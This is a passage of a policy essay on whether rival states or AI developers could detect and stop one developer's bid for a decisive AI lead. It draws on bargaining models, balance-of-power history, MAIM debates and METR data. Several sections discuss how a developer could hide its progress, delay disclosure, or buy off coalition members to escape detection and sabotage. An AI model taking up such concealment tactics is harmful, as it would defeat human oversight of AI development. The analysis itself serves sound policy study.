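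Powell's model has only two states, and their relative strength never changes. He notes that it therefore can't test the argument that more potential blocking coalitions make war less likely. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, instead allow any number of countries, whose military strength varies over time, partly by chance. They also assume that everyone is fully informed, so wars in their model can't result from misjudging an opponent's willingness to fight.

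A shift in strength can be enough to cause a war, because a rising power can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. Suppose that A and a coalition of its rivals divide benefits of 100 a year for ten years. The coalition would win a war today with probability 0.6, but from next year its chance will be only 0.1. Fighting would reduce its benefits by 5 a year, whether it wins or loses. Fighting now is therefore worth 10 × (60 − 5) = 550 to the coalition. If it waits, A can give it at most 100 this year, and after that it can count on only the 10 − 5 = 5 a year that it could get by fighting. Waiting is worth at most 100 + 9 × 5 = 145, so the coalition attacks.

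If the coalition's chance of winning fell only to 0.57, waiting could be worth as much as 100 + 9 × 52 = 568 to the coalition, and A could offer it enough to prevent a war. Inspections alone don't solve this problem, since the coalition in the example already knows exactly how the balance will shift. Pacing might solve it, if each year's shift became small enough for A to compensate for. With several rivals, A would have to satisfy each one that could start a war, and those rivals might also worry about one another's growth.

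### What states have done when one grew strong

European history gives the theory some support. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. States therefore seem to have tolerated a leader until it was near dominance, which is reasonable if leaders grow by a few percent a year. If a leader doubles its relative strength every few months, a coalition that waits that long would often form too late.

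Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied five centuries of alliances and found that states balanced against the leading power much less often in the global maritime system than in Europe. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

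An AI leader might resemble either a sea power or a land power. A company that rents out its models to everyone is like a sea power, and its customers may prefer to stay on good terms with it. If it used the same models to disable other states' defences, it would be much more like a land power with an army on their border. Unlike a navy, which can't march on a foreign capital, an AI developer may be able to switch quickly from trade to coercion. Its rivals could spend years allied with it and then have little time to change sides.

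Europe may also be unusual. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of states balancing or failing to balance in other regions and earlier periods. It examines whether the threat of hegemony usually provokes resistance and whether balanced systems have been more common than dominated ones, and concludes that the non-European evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered all its main rivals, and Rome did much the same around the Mediterranean.

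Lebow and Valentino (2009) conclude in *Lost in transition* that the European and international systems have almost never had a hegemon. This is compatible with Kaufman and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the opposite, in part because the two studies cover different places. They also use different definitions. Lebow and Valentino count a state as a hegemon only if it could arrange the system to suit itself, at the other major powers' expense, for an extended period, while Kaufman and colleagues treat dominance as a matter of degree.

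Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a scholar's summary of his review of four books, concludes that only a weak version of the theory survives the evidence. In that version, states may balance as Waltz described without producing the balanced system he predicted. This gap is important for coalition deterrence because a developer would be deterred by the expectation that its rivals will succeed, and history gives better reason to expect them to try than to succeed.

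### The spread among developers in December 2026

Applying this to AI requires an estimate of each developer's capability share, and model rankings are a poor substitute. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Google's Gemini 4 was also among the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models were some months behind.

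A ranking of developers doesn't show how far apart they are. The divisions 120, 100, 80 and 160, 80, 60 produce the same ranking, but in the first any two developers can stop the third, while in the second the leader can't be stopped even by the other two together. Test scores don't measure these distances either, because a model that scores 10 percent higher need not give its owner 10 percent more power.

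Model rankings cover only released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. The rankings average over many skills, few of which would matter in a bid for dominance. They measure how good one copy of a model is, but a developer's strength also depends on how many copies it can run. A company with the second-best model and three times as many chips might well be stronger than the company with the best model.

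Counting chips instead would be better in some ways but could also mislead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An estimate of capability share would have to combine chips, algorithms, staff and, for a state, its armed forces. Any choice of weights could be disputed.

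A lag measured in months is more informative than a rank, but a lag that is harmless when progress is slow could be decisive when progress is fast. Suppose a leader has four rivals, each six months behind, and strength is proportional to some measure of capability. If that measure doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as strong as each rival and has 26 percent of the group's total strength. If it doubles every three months, the leader is four times as strong as each rival and has half the total.

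A follower can narrow a lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The follower gains some of the leader's abilities without repeating all of its research. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026) that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

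How much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers is disputed. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap with US developers has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

The formal theory assumes that one actor's gain is another's loss, but an actor can copy an ability without taking it from its owner. Copying can therefore restore a balance without an attack. If copying adds 20 units to each of the weaker actors in the division into 160, 80 and 60, the leader keeps its 160, but the total rises from 300 to 340, so the leader now has less than half.

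However, distillation requires access to the stronger model. A developer preparing a bid for dominance could keep its best model to itself, leaving its rivals nothing to copy when they most needed to catch up. Distillation also doesn't give rivals more chips. By narrowing the gap between public models, it may make developers look more evenly matched than they are, which would lead a coalition to overrate its strength.

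Finally, the result depends on who counts as one actor. Suppose, for illustration, that three American companies have 80, 70 and 60 units, and two Chinese companies have 50 and 40. As five separate companies, all are essential, and the largest has 27 percent of the total. If the American government took over its three companies, it would control 210 of the 300 units. The Chinese companies could not stop it even if they cooperated perfectly, unless sabotage was more than twice as efficient as defence. One government's decision can therefore suddenly make a stable distribution unstable, even if nobody's models change.

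## Whether a bid can be seen and stopped in time

Even a coalition strong enough to stop A can act too late. It succeeds only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < warning time.

The warning time runs from the first sign an outsider could see to the moment when the coalition can no longer reverse A's lead. Suppose its members need three months to be sure of what they are seeing, one month to agree and one month to disable the project. If the warning time is eight months, they have three months to spare. If AI speeds up A's research so that the warning time falls to four months, the coalition is a month late, even though it is no weaker than before.

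A therefore only has to hide its dash until the coalition's spare time has run out.

### More developers to watch and more members to consult

Detection takes longer when there are more developers to watch. Suppose an intelligence service needs two weeks to examine a laboratory thoroughly. With three laboratories, it returns to each every six weeks, so a bid that starts at a random moment goes unexamined for three weeks on average. With twelve laboratories, the average is twelve weeks. False alarms also become more likely. If each harmless project has a 5 percent chance per year of looking like a bid for dominance, the annual chance of at least one false alarm is 14 percent with three projects and 46 percent with twelve. A service that has raised several false alarms may wait for stronger evidence the next time.

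A larger coalition can detect a bid sooner if its members share what they learn. If each member has an independent 30 percent chance of spotting the bid in any month, detection takes 3.3 months on average with one member and 1.3 months with four. But governments often withhold intelligence to protect their sources, and a member that can't explain its warning may not convince the others.

More members usually slow the decision, though how much depends on the rule. Suppose each of four members has an 80 percent chance of making up its mind within a month:

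| Who has to agree | Chance of a decision within a month |
|---|---|
| All four | 41% |
| Any three | 82% |
| Any one, acting alone | 99.8% |

MAIM in effect uses the last rule, which is fast but lets any one government's mistake start an attack. Joint action also takes longer to prepare because the members have to agree on targets and timing. Each additional government that knows the plan gives A another chance to learn of it.

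### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in which David Abecassis set out his objections to MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, based partly on Mazarr's earlier work, and finds MAIM doubtful on nearly all of them:

| Condition | The essay's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A can't reach its goal without crossing the red line | Fully automated AI research is so close to the goal that crossing the line leaves little time to respond |
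| Rivals can monitor the line | Developers themselves can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less |
| Rivals can communicate the line clearly | AI's help to researchers grows smoothly, so A can advance in steps too small to justify an attack |
| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | They could probably slow the project but not stop it |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk escalation, though starting with smaller ones could demonstrate resolve |
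| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Delay is a small cost compared with world dominance, and harsher punishment could lead to a wider war |
| A responds to costs and benefits | Leaders may avoid a gamble, but fear or ambition could make them reckless |

The first three conditions cause the most trouble. The essay compares MAIM with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but a large-scale attack would be unmistakable. With AI, both the response and the event that triggers it would be uncertain.

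Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or at gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. This would give more warning, because a chip factory or a large data centre is visible long before anyone trains a superintelligence. But many harmless projects would cross that line too, and forbidding them would sacrifice some of the benefits of advanced AI.

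Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is a clear trigger, the victim can see it coming and trace it to its source, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks all four of these features. They think three other features of nuclear deterrence are uncertain for MAIM: enough of the victim's missiles would survive to retaliate, those missiles would very probably get through, and nuclear weapons don't escape their owners' control.

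Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. That is a good answer to the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike, but it doesn't address the unclear trigger, the poor visibility or the doubt about whether sabotage works. Those three problems determine how quickly rivals could respond.

Wildeford and Delaney add that A could deter the saboteurs by threatening massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Each of these would lengthen at least one of the coalition's three delays, and the threat of retaliation would probably have the most effect on the decision to act.

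### What outsiders can see

In his essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold identifies four problems with watching a rival's progress:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to track, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence services can confirm it.
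- Many laboratories work on frontier AI, some of them at several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States alone.
- Spying provokes the other side, which can't easily tell an attempt to monitor its progress from an attempt to steal its methods.

Poor visibility can lead to two opposite mistakes. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States sabotages the project because it thinks China is trying to build superintelligence. In the other, the United States misses a powerful new model design and does nothing. Demanding more evidence before acting makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely.

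Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* casts doubt on states' common assumption that they will recognise the last step before superintelligence when a rival reaches it. The essay calls this difficulty "threshold observability" and treats it as a limit of the nuclear analogy.

Evidence from 2026 strengthens Arnold's point about algorithms. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and reveals that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, notes that laws in California and New York use that number to identify frontier models. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model above that threshold, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

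About 12,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could complete such a run in 100 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same result would take 4,000 chips a year later and about 1,300 the year after that. A limit on the size of a single training run would therefore miss more and more of the runs that could achieve this result. Total computing power is still informative, because Kaplan expects developers to keep needing a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training. A rival trying to automate all its research would probably still need large data centres, but they might look much like those of a company serving many customers.

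Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, which can add a great deal of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based partly on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. Inspectors relying on loss would therefore have been more concerned about the weaker model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. Researchers disagree about what this means.

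Outsiders also see a developer's best models late. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's index. Anthropic's strongest public model in early December scored only 179.4, so anyone judging the company by its products was more than two months behind. By November its best internal model had reached 186.3, about two months ahead of the public model at the pace its internal models had improved since August. These delays arose in ordinary business, and a developer preparing a bid for dominance would have a reason to lengthen them.

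Even people inside a laboratory can find the evidence hard to interpret. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. This is a milder form of Arnold's espionage problem, since information that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up.

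### What a delay costs

A coalition's delays matter more when AI improves faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled human would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and tenfold in a year.

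A coalition that needs six months to respond therefore has to start when models reach about a third of the task length it considers dangerous. Suppose that length is a month of work for a person, or 160 working hours. The coalition would have to start responding at about 50 hours. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, so on this trend they would reach 50 in a little over three months. The 160 hours are only an illustration, and nobody knows what task length would make a decisive advantage possible, or whether any would.

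The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their current length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured time horizon of 27 hours could then correspond to a true one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A might already have passed the 50-hour trigger, or might be more than seven months away from it.

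Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measurements greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares estimates based on METR's tasks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The length of task that AI can complete with 80 percent success is 33 times as long in the METR-based estimates as in the OpenAI data, and 41 times as long as in the Google data. If the internal data are the better guide, rivals have more time than benchmarks suggest, and the greater danger is that they attack too early.

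The pace may also change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably now mostly because of AI. Human researchers' work is only one input to progress, so she estimates that AI must be multiplying it by about ten. If this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back. Rivals have to plan without knowing whether the acceleration will continue.

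Fast progress also makes sabotage more valuable. But Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He expects attacks on AI chips to fall similarly short. A developer whose training run is spoiled can also return to an earlier saved version. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both without stopping either.

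But if A loses six months while its rivals continue at the METR pace, the length of the tasks their models can complete grows about threefold, and A's models don't improve. A four-month lead would become a two-month deficit. Sabotage can therefore undo a lead without ending the project, so long as A can't do the same to its rivals. It may also put one of the saboteurs in the lead, and the others would then have to worry about it.

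A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a model as a form of sabotage because it also narrows the developer's lead. Theft is less provocative than a missile strike and could be quicker than wrecking a data centre. But it would help only a rival with enough chips to run the model, and would spread a dangerous system to more owners.

### The reply on espionage and transparency

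Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to give states enough information at first. Later, states could demand checks on where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres.

Abecassis says that using the threat of sabotage to make A accept inspections is circular, because without inspections the others can't tell when to carry out the threat. He thinks they would have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which A would probably treat as blackmail.

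If espionage can reveal a large and obvious breach, rivals might be able to enforce a crude limit before they have inspections, use it to obtain some access, and tighten it as they learn more. Hendrycks and Khoja describe roughly this process, and argue that governments won't adopt inspections without some such pressure. This process takes time, though, and has to start while spies can still get in.

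Voluntary disclosure might shorten the first stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are useful to rivals only if somebody can check them, and Anthropic plans to admit independent evaluators partly for that purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that basic records of computer use could not verify a slowdown if a company tried to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. Those audits require the company's cooperation, which a first mover is the least likely to give.

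### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Even if the coalition sees A's rise in time, it may be unable to rely on A's promise not to abuse its strength. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a rival's growth does not by itself explain a preventive war, since a bargain would spare both sides the losses of fighting. In his account, war results because the rising state can't bind itself to keep the bargain once it is strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that if power shifts far and fast enough, that state is certain to want to break its promise.

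The ten-year example in the previous section, in which war was worth 55 a year to the coalition, shows how large a shift in power would lead to war. The most A can offer this year to prevent war is all 100, which is 45 more than the coalition would get by fighting. But if the coalition's chance of winning is about to fall, then by waiting it loses one unit in each of the nine remaining years for every percentage point of the fall. It therefore attacks if the fall is greater than 45/9 = 5 points. If the two sides expected to deal with each other for 46 years, a fall of more than one point would be enough.

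A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that there is a significant risk of war for this reason as advanced AI approaches. The shift in power could be very large, and a promise about how A will use a superintelligence would be hard to enforce once A has built one.

Better visibility can prevent such a war by deterring the bid, as well as by giving the coalition more time. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a model he developed with Alexandre Debs. A state chooses whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power. If its rivals can observe the choice perfectly, the state knows that investing would bring an attack, so it doesn't invest, and peace always holds. In the model, preventive war happens only when rivals are uncertain whether the state has invested. A state may then invest in the hope of escaping notice,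 and its rivals may attack a state that hasn't invested. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had, shows how damaging that mistake can be.

Unlike spending on a secret weapons programme, much of the investment that could lead to dominance in AI is also commercially profitable. So even if A's rivals knew exactly what it was building, they might still be unsure what the system could do or how A would use it.

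### Four years of atomic monopoly

The United States faced a shift of this kind after 1945. It had the only atomic bombs and could expect to lose that monopoly eventually. Some Americans wanted to act before that happened. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman did not adopt the idea, and NSC 68, a major policy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war.

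Several things made a strike unattractive, even though the commitment problem alone would lead us to expect one. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. NSC 68 judged that even an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In the model's terms, the chance of winning was too low and the cost of fighting too high.

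American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces within a week, but by then the project had already succeeded.

This case is some evidence that governments don't always attack when a rival is about to grow stronger. It is weaker evidence about a bid for a decisive AI lead, because the Soviet bomb ended an American advantage without leaving the United States defenceless. A rival that expected A to dominate it completely would have more reason to strike, if it saw the bid in time.

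### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iraq and Iran are useful cases because other states attacked their nuclear sites, though neither country was close to dominating the world.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid ended any prospect of using that reactor for a bomb, but whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb is disputed, because French technicians and international inspectors would have made Osirak difficult to misuse. Afterwards Iraq greatly expanded its secret nuclear work and turned to enriching uranium at hidden sites. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme, and inspectors found much that foreign intelligence had missed.

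Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck three sites, including the deeply buried plant at Fordow, on 22 June. American intelligence initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The twelve-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to its government, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 in Israel. Iran also suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

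Both attackers had advantages that a coalition facing A might lack. They knew where the main sites were, and the work there took years. International inspectors had measured Iran's uranium stock shortly before the war. A delay of a year or two could matter more in AI than it did in Iran, since at the current pace of progress, the length of tasks AI can complete grows at least tenfold in that time. But bombs can't destroy what A's researchers know, and the researchers could continue elsewhere with fewer chips.

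The strikes also made later work harder to see. Iraq hid its new programme, and Iran shut inspectors out. If A reacted likewise, a successful attack would delay A but leave the coalition with less warning of the next attempt.

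## Whether coalition members will act or leave it to others

A's rivals may see its bid in time and have the strength to stop it, yet still do nothing because each would rather another rival acted. If B disables A's project, C, D and E become as safe as B, but only B bears the burden of the attack and has to fear A's revenge.

Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. B can't keep the others from enjoying it, and there is no less of it for B when they do. Mancur Olson argued in his 1965 book on collective action that people who act separately supply too little of such goods, even when all of them would gain from having more. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) extended the argument to deterrence. In their model, an ally adds to the joint defence only while the next unit is worth its cost to that ally, regardless of its value to the others.

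Suppose B is twice the size of C and values their joint defence twice as highly. Each unit costs 9:

| Unit of joint defence | Worth to B | Worth to C | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Fifth | 4 | 2 | 6 |

B buys three units. C would buy one if it were alone, but B's three already protect it, so it buys none. B pays the whole cost but gets only two-thirds of the benefit. Neither buys a fourth unit, although it would cost 9 and is worth 12 to the pair. If they agreed in advance to split the cost of every unit two to one, B would pay 6 for the fourth and C would pay 3, and both would want it.

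NATO showed a similar pattern in 1964. The United States, by far its largest member, spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Across the alliance, the rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation was only moderate partly because some members also armed for their own purposes. Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent the second-largest share because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. But for pipelines, depots and other common facilities, members had negotiated what percentage each would pay, and the larger economies contributed a smaller share of their income than the smaller ones.

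Some distrust among allies can increase what they contribute. B may build the means to sabotage A partly because it might one day need them against C. Free riding can also decrease in an emergency. Olson and Zeckhauser note that Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as the United States added more and more to Allied strength.

### When one action is enough

If any one rival can stop A alone, as MAIM's supporters claim, the rivals face the game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). One volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers.

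Let b be what each rival gains if somebody stops A, c the cost to a rival that acts, and r the ratio c/b. If B acts, it gets b − c for certain. If it waits, it gets b unless all the others wait too. When the rivals can't coordinate, they settle into acting with a probability that makes the two choices equally good. If acting were clearly better, they would all act, and then each would do better by waiting. With n rivals that each wait with probability w, the choices are equally good when

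w^(n − 1) = r.

The chance that nobody acts is w^n, which equals r^(n/(n − 1)). If acting costs a fifth of what it gains, so that r = 0.2, the results are:

| Rivals | Chance that a particular rival acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

Each extra rival makes the others less willing to act, which slightly outweighs the chance that the new rival acts, so the chance of failure rises toward a limit of 20 percent. On average each rival ends up with b − c, the same as it would have had by acting, so no rival gains from the chance to free-ride.

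Whether this ruins deterrence depends on the cost. Suppose A's dash would succeed with probability 0.9 if no rival acted and would certainly fail if any did. At r = 0.2, A's chance of success is only 0.18 even with a hundred rivals, far below the 0.47 at which it would make the dash. At r = 0.6, its chance is 0.32 with two rivals and 0.46 with four, both low enough to deter it, but 0.51 with ten, which is not.

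The rivals can avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand that C will act. C then knows that nobody else will, and would rather act than live under A's rule, so the agreement needs no enforcement. *Let George Do It*, which discusses Diekmann's game, observes that many large groups do overcome free riding. A coalition in which one member obviously has the most at stake may also be more reliable than a coalition of equals, because everyone can see who will have to act. Olson called a group "privileged" if its members would gain from supplying the good even at their own expense, according to Wikisum's *Olson*, a set of student notes on his book. Every rival in the volunteer's dilemma meets that condition, yet they may all still wait for someone else to act.

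### When several have to act together

Confidence in the others has opposite effects depending on how many rivals it takes to stop A. Suppose there are four, acting costs each a fifth of what it would gain, and they decide independently:

| What it takes to stop A | B should act if it thinks each of the others is |
|---|---|
| Any one rival | less than 42% likely to act |
| Any three rivals | between 31% and 92% likely to act |
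| All four rivals | more than 58% likely to act |
| No fixed number, with each action cutting A's chance of success by 25 points | likely to act or not, since acting always pays |

When all four rivals are needed, none can free-ride, but each fears bearing the consequences of an attack that fails because another stayed out. If they all expect failure, they all stay out, which fulfills the expectation. A firm public promise from C to attack would then encourage the others to join. When one rival is enough, the same promise lets the others leave the attack to C, which is disastrous if C breaks its promise but otherwise harmless.

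The last row is the easiest case and matches the earlier example in which acting cost 3. When acting cost 5, the same rivals were in a prisoner's dilemma. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a University of Warwick paper, derives a similar result for two countries that each choose between defending their region and defending only their own territory.

### Passing the buck and being dragged into war

Buck-passing means leaving another threatened actor to resist the threat. The opposite mistake is chain-ganging, in which a state follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, asked why Europe's great powers chain-ganged in 1914 but passed the buck in 1938 and 1939, even though Germany threatened much the same balance of power both times.

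They argue that the powers' beliefs about attack and defence had changed. Before 1914, most governments expected short wars, so they feared that an ally left to fight alone might collapse within weeks. Its partners therefore had to join at once and in full strength. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then France's prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. By the 1930s the same governments remembered the trenches and expected any attacker to get stuck. Stalin thought France and Britain could hold out for a long time without him, and France's collapse in 1940 astonished him.

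Waiting made it much harder for France and Britain to resist Germany. In September 1938 Germany needed most of its army to attack Czechoslovakia, which had 34 good divisions and strong fortifications. That would have left only eight German divisions facing France, behind a defensive line that was 5 percent complete. France did not fight, because Britain offered no help. When France and Britain declared war a year later, Czechoslovakia's army was gone and Germany had 35 divisions available in the west.

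Beliefs may not have been the whole cause, since Christensen and Snyder concede that French leaders sometimes exaggerated Germany's defences to excuse a decision they had already made. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the other half of the theory is logically flawed and that the First World War is not an example of it.

If the theory is right, both leading views of AI create a problem for a coalition. Governments that don't believe any lead will be decisive can expect the others to hold out against A, so they have less reason to help. Governments that expect A to win within weeks will act together, but they may also follow the first one to raise a false alarm.

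### Buying off a member

A can also pay its rivals not to act. In the earlier example, each of four rivals would act because acting was worth 4 and cost 3. Once the dash has begun, each therefore gains only 1 by acting, so A can keep it from acting by paying slightly more than that. If A pays two of them, its chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The dash is then worth about 25 − 2 = 23, more than the 20 A already has. Each of the two accepts a 50 percent chance of losing everything for a payment of about 1, because most of the benefit of its action would have gone to the others.

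The state of Qin used such methods on its way to conquering the rest of China in 221 BC. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui counts 51 wars that Qin began against other great powers from 356 BC onwards. Alliances responded to only eight of them, and Qin defeated or dissolved five of those eight. It won 47 of the 51 wars.

In 312 BC Qin was weaker than either Qi or Chu, which were allied. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to break with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six li. Furious, the king of Chu attacked Qin twice with little preparation and lost 600 li of his own land, while Qi did not intervene. In 247 BC an alliance led by a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, the alliance fell apart,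 and Qin's six rivals never again formed an effective alliance.

Qin's six rivals wanted one another's land, and 27 of the period's 95 great-power wars were fought among them. For decades it was also unclear which state was the main threat. Qi was stronger than Qin until 288 BC, and Qin took advantage of that to turn the others against Qi. Qi's defeat in 284 BC left Qin as the obvious danger, but by then most of the states that might have stopped Qin were badly weakened.

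Bribery helped Qin conquer China, but Hui gives more weight to reforms that let Qin conscript and tax its population far more thoroughly than before. The case still shows that a coalition can fail even when its members have generations to see the danger. An AI developer could similarly offer members computing power, access to its best model or a guaranteed place in the new order. Chu's mistake was to give up its ally before receiving the land, and a promise of good treatment after A has won would be even harder to enforce.

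### The League of Nations

After the First World War, states tried to solve the problem with a general promise. Members of the League of Nations agreed to collective security, under which all would act against any member that attacked another. The League's founding treaty required them to cut off trade with an aggressor.

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of railway near Mukden in Manchuria, blamed Chinese saboteurs, and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the League of Nations. In October the League's Council voted 13 to 1 that Japan should withdraw, but the resolution failed because it needed unanimity and Japan had voted against it. The Council then sent a commission under the British peer Lord Lytton, which reached Manchuria in April 1932, after Japan had set up a puppet state there. The League's Assembly accepted the commission's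 findings in February 1933, 17 months after the explosion. Japan walked out, kept Manchuria, and faced no sanctions.

No member wanted to go first. Britain and France were in the middle of the Depression, had colonies in Asia that Japan could attack, and could not have sent a strong enough fleet without exposing themselves elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union were not members, so an embargo might only have shifted trade to the Americans.

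The League did act when Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* dates the first sanctions to 11 October. Members banned loans to Italy, imports from it and some exports to it. The export ban left out oil, coal, steel, pig iron, copper and cotton. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* quotes Winston Churchill's complaint that the League forbade the sale of aluminium, almost the only metal Italy produced in surplus.

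The choice of goods reflected the economic harm that sanctions would do to the countries imposing them. According to RGS History's *The Abyssinian Crisis, 1934-36*, Britain opposed a ban on coal because it would have put 30,000 miners' jobs at risk. The League left out oil because it expected the United States to supply Italy instead. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships carrying troops and supplies. History Learning's *Abyssinia 1935* explains that it did so partly because it overestimated Italy's navy.

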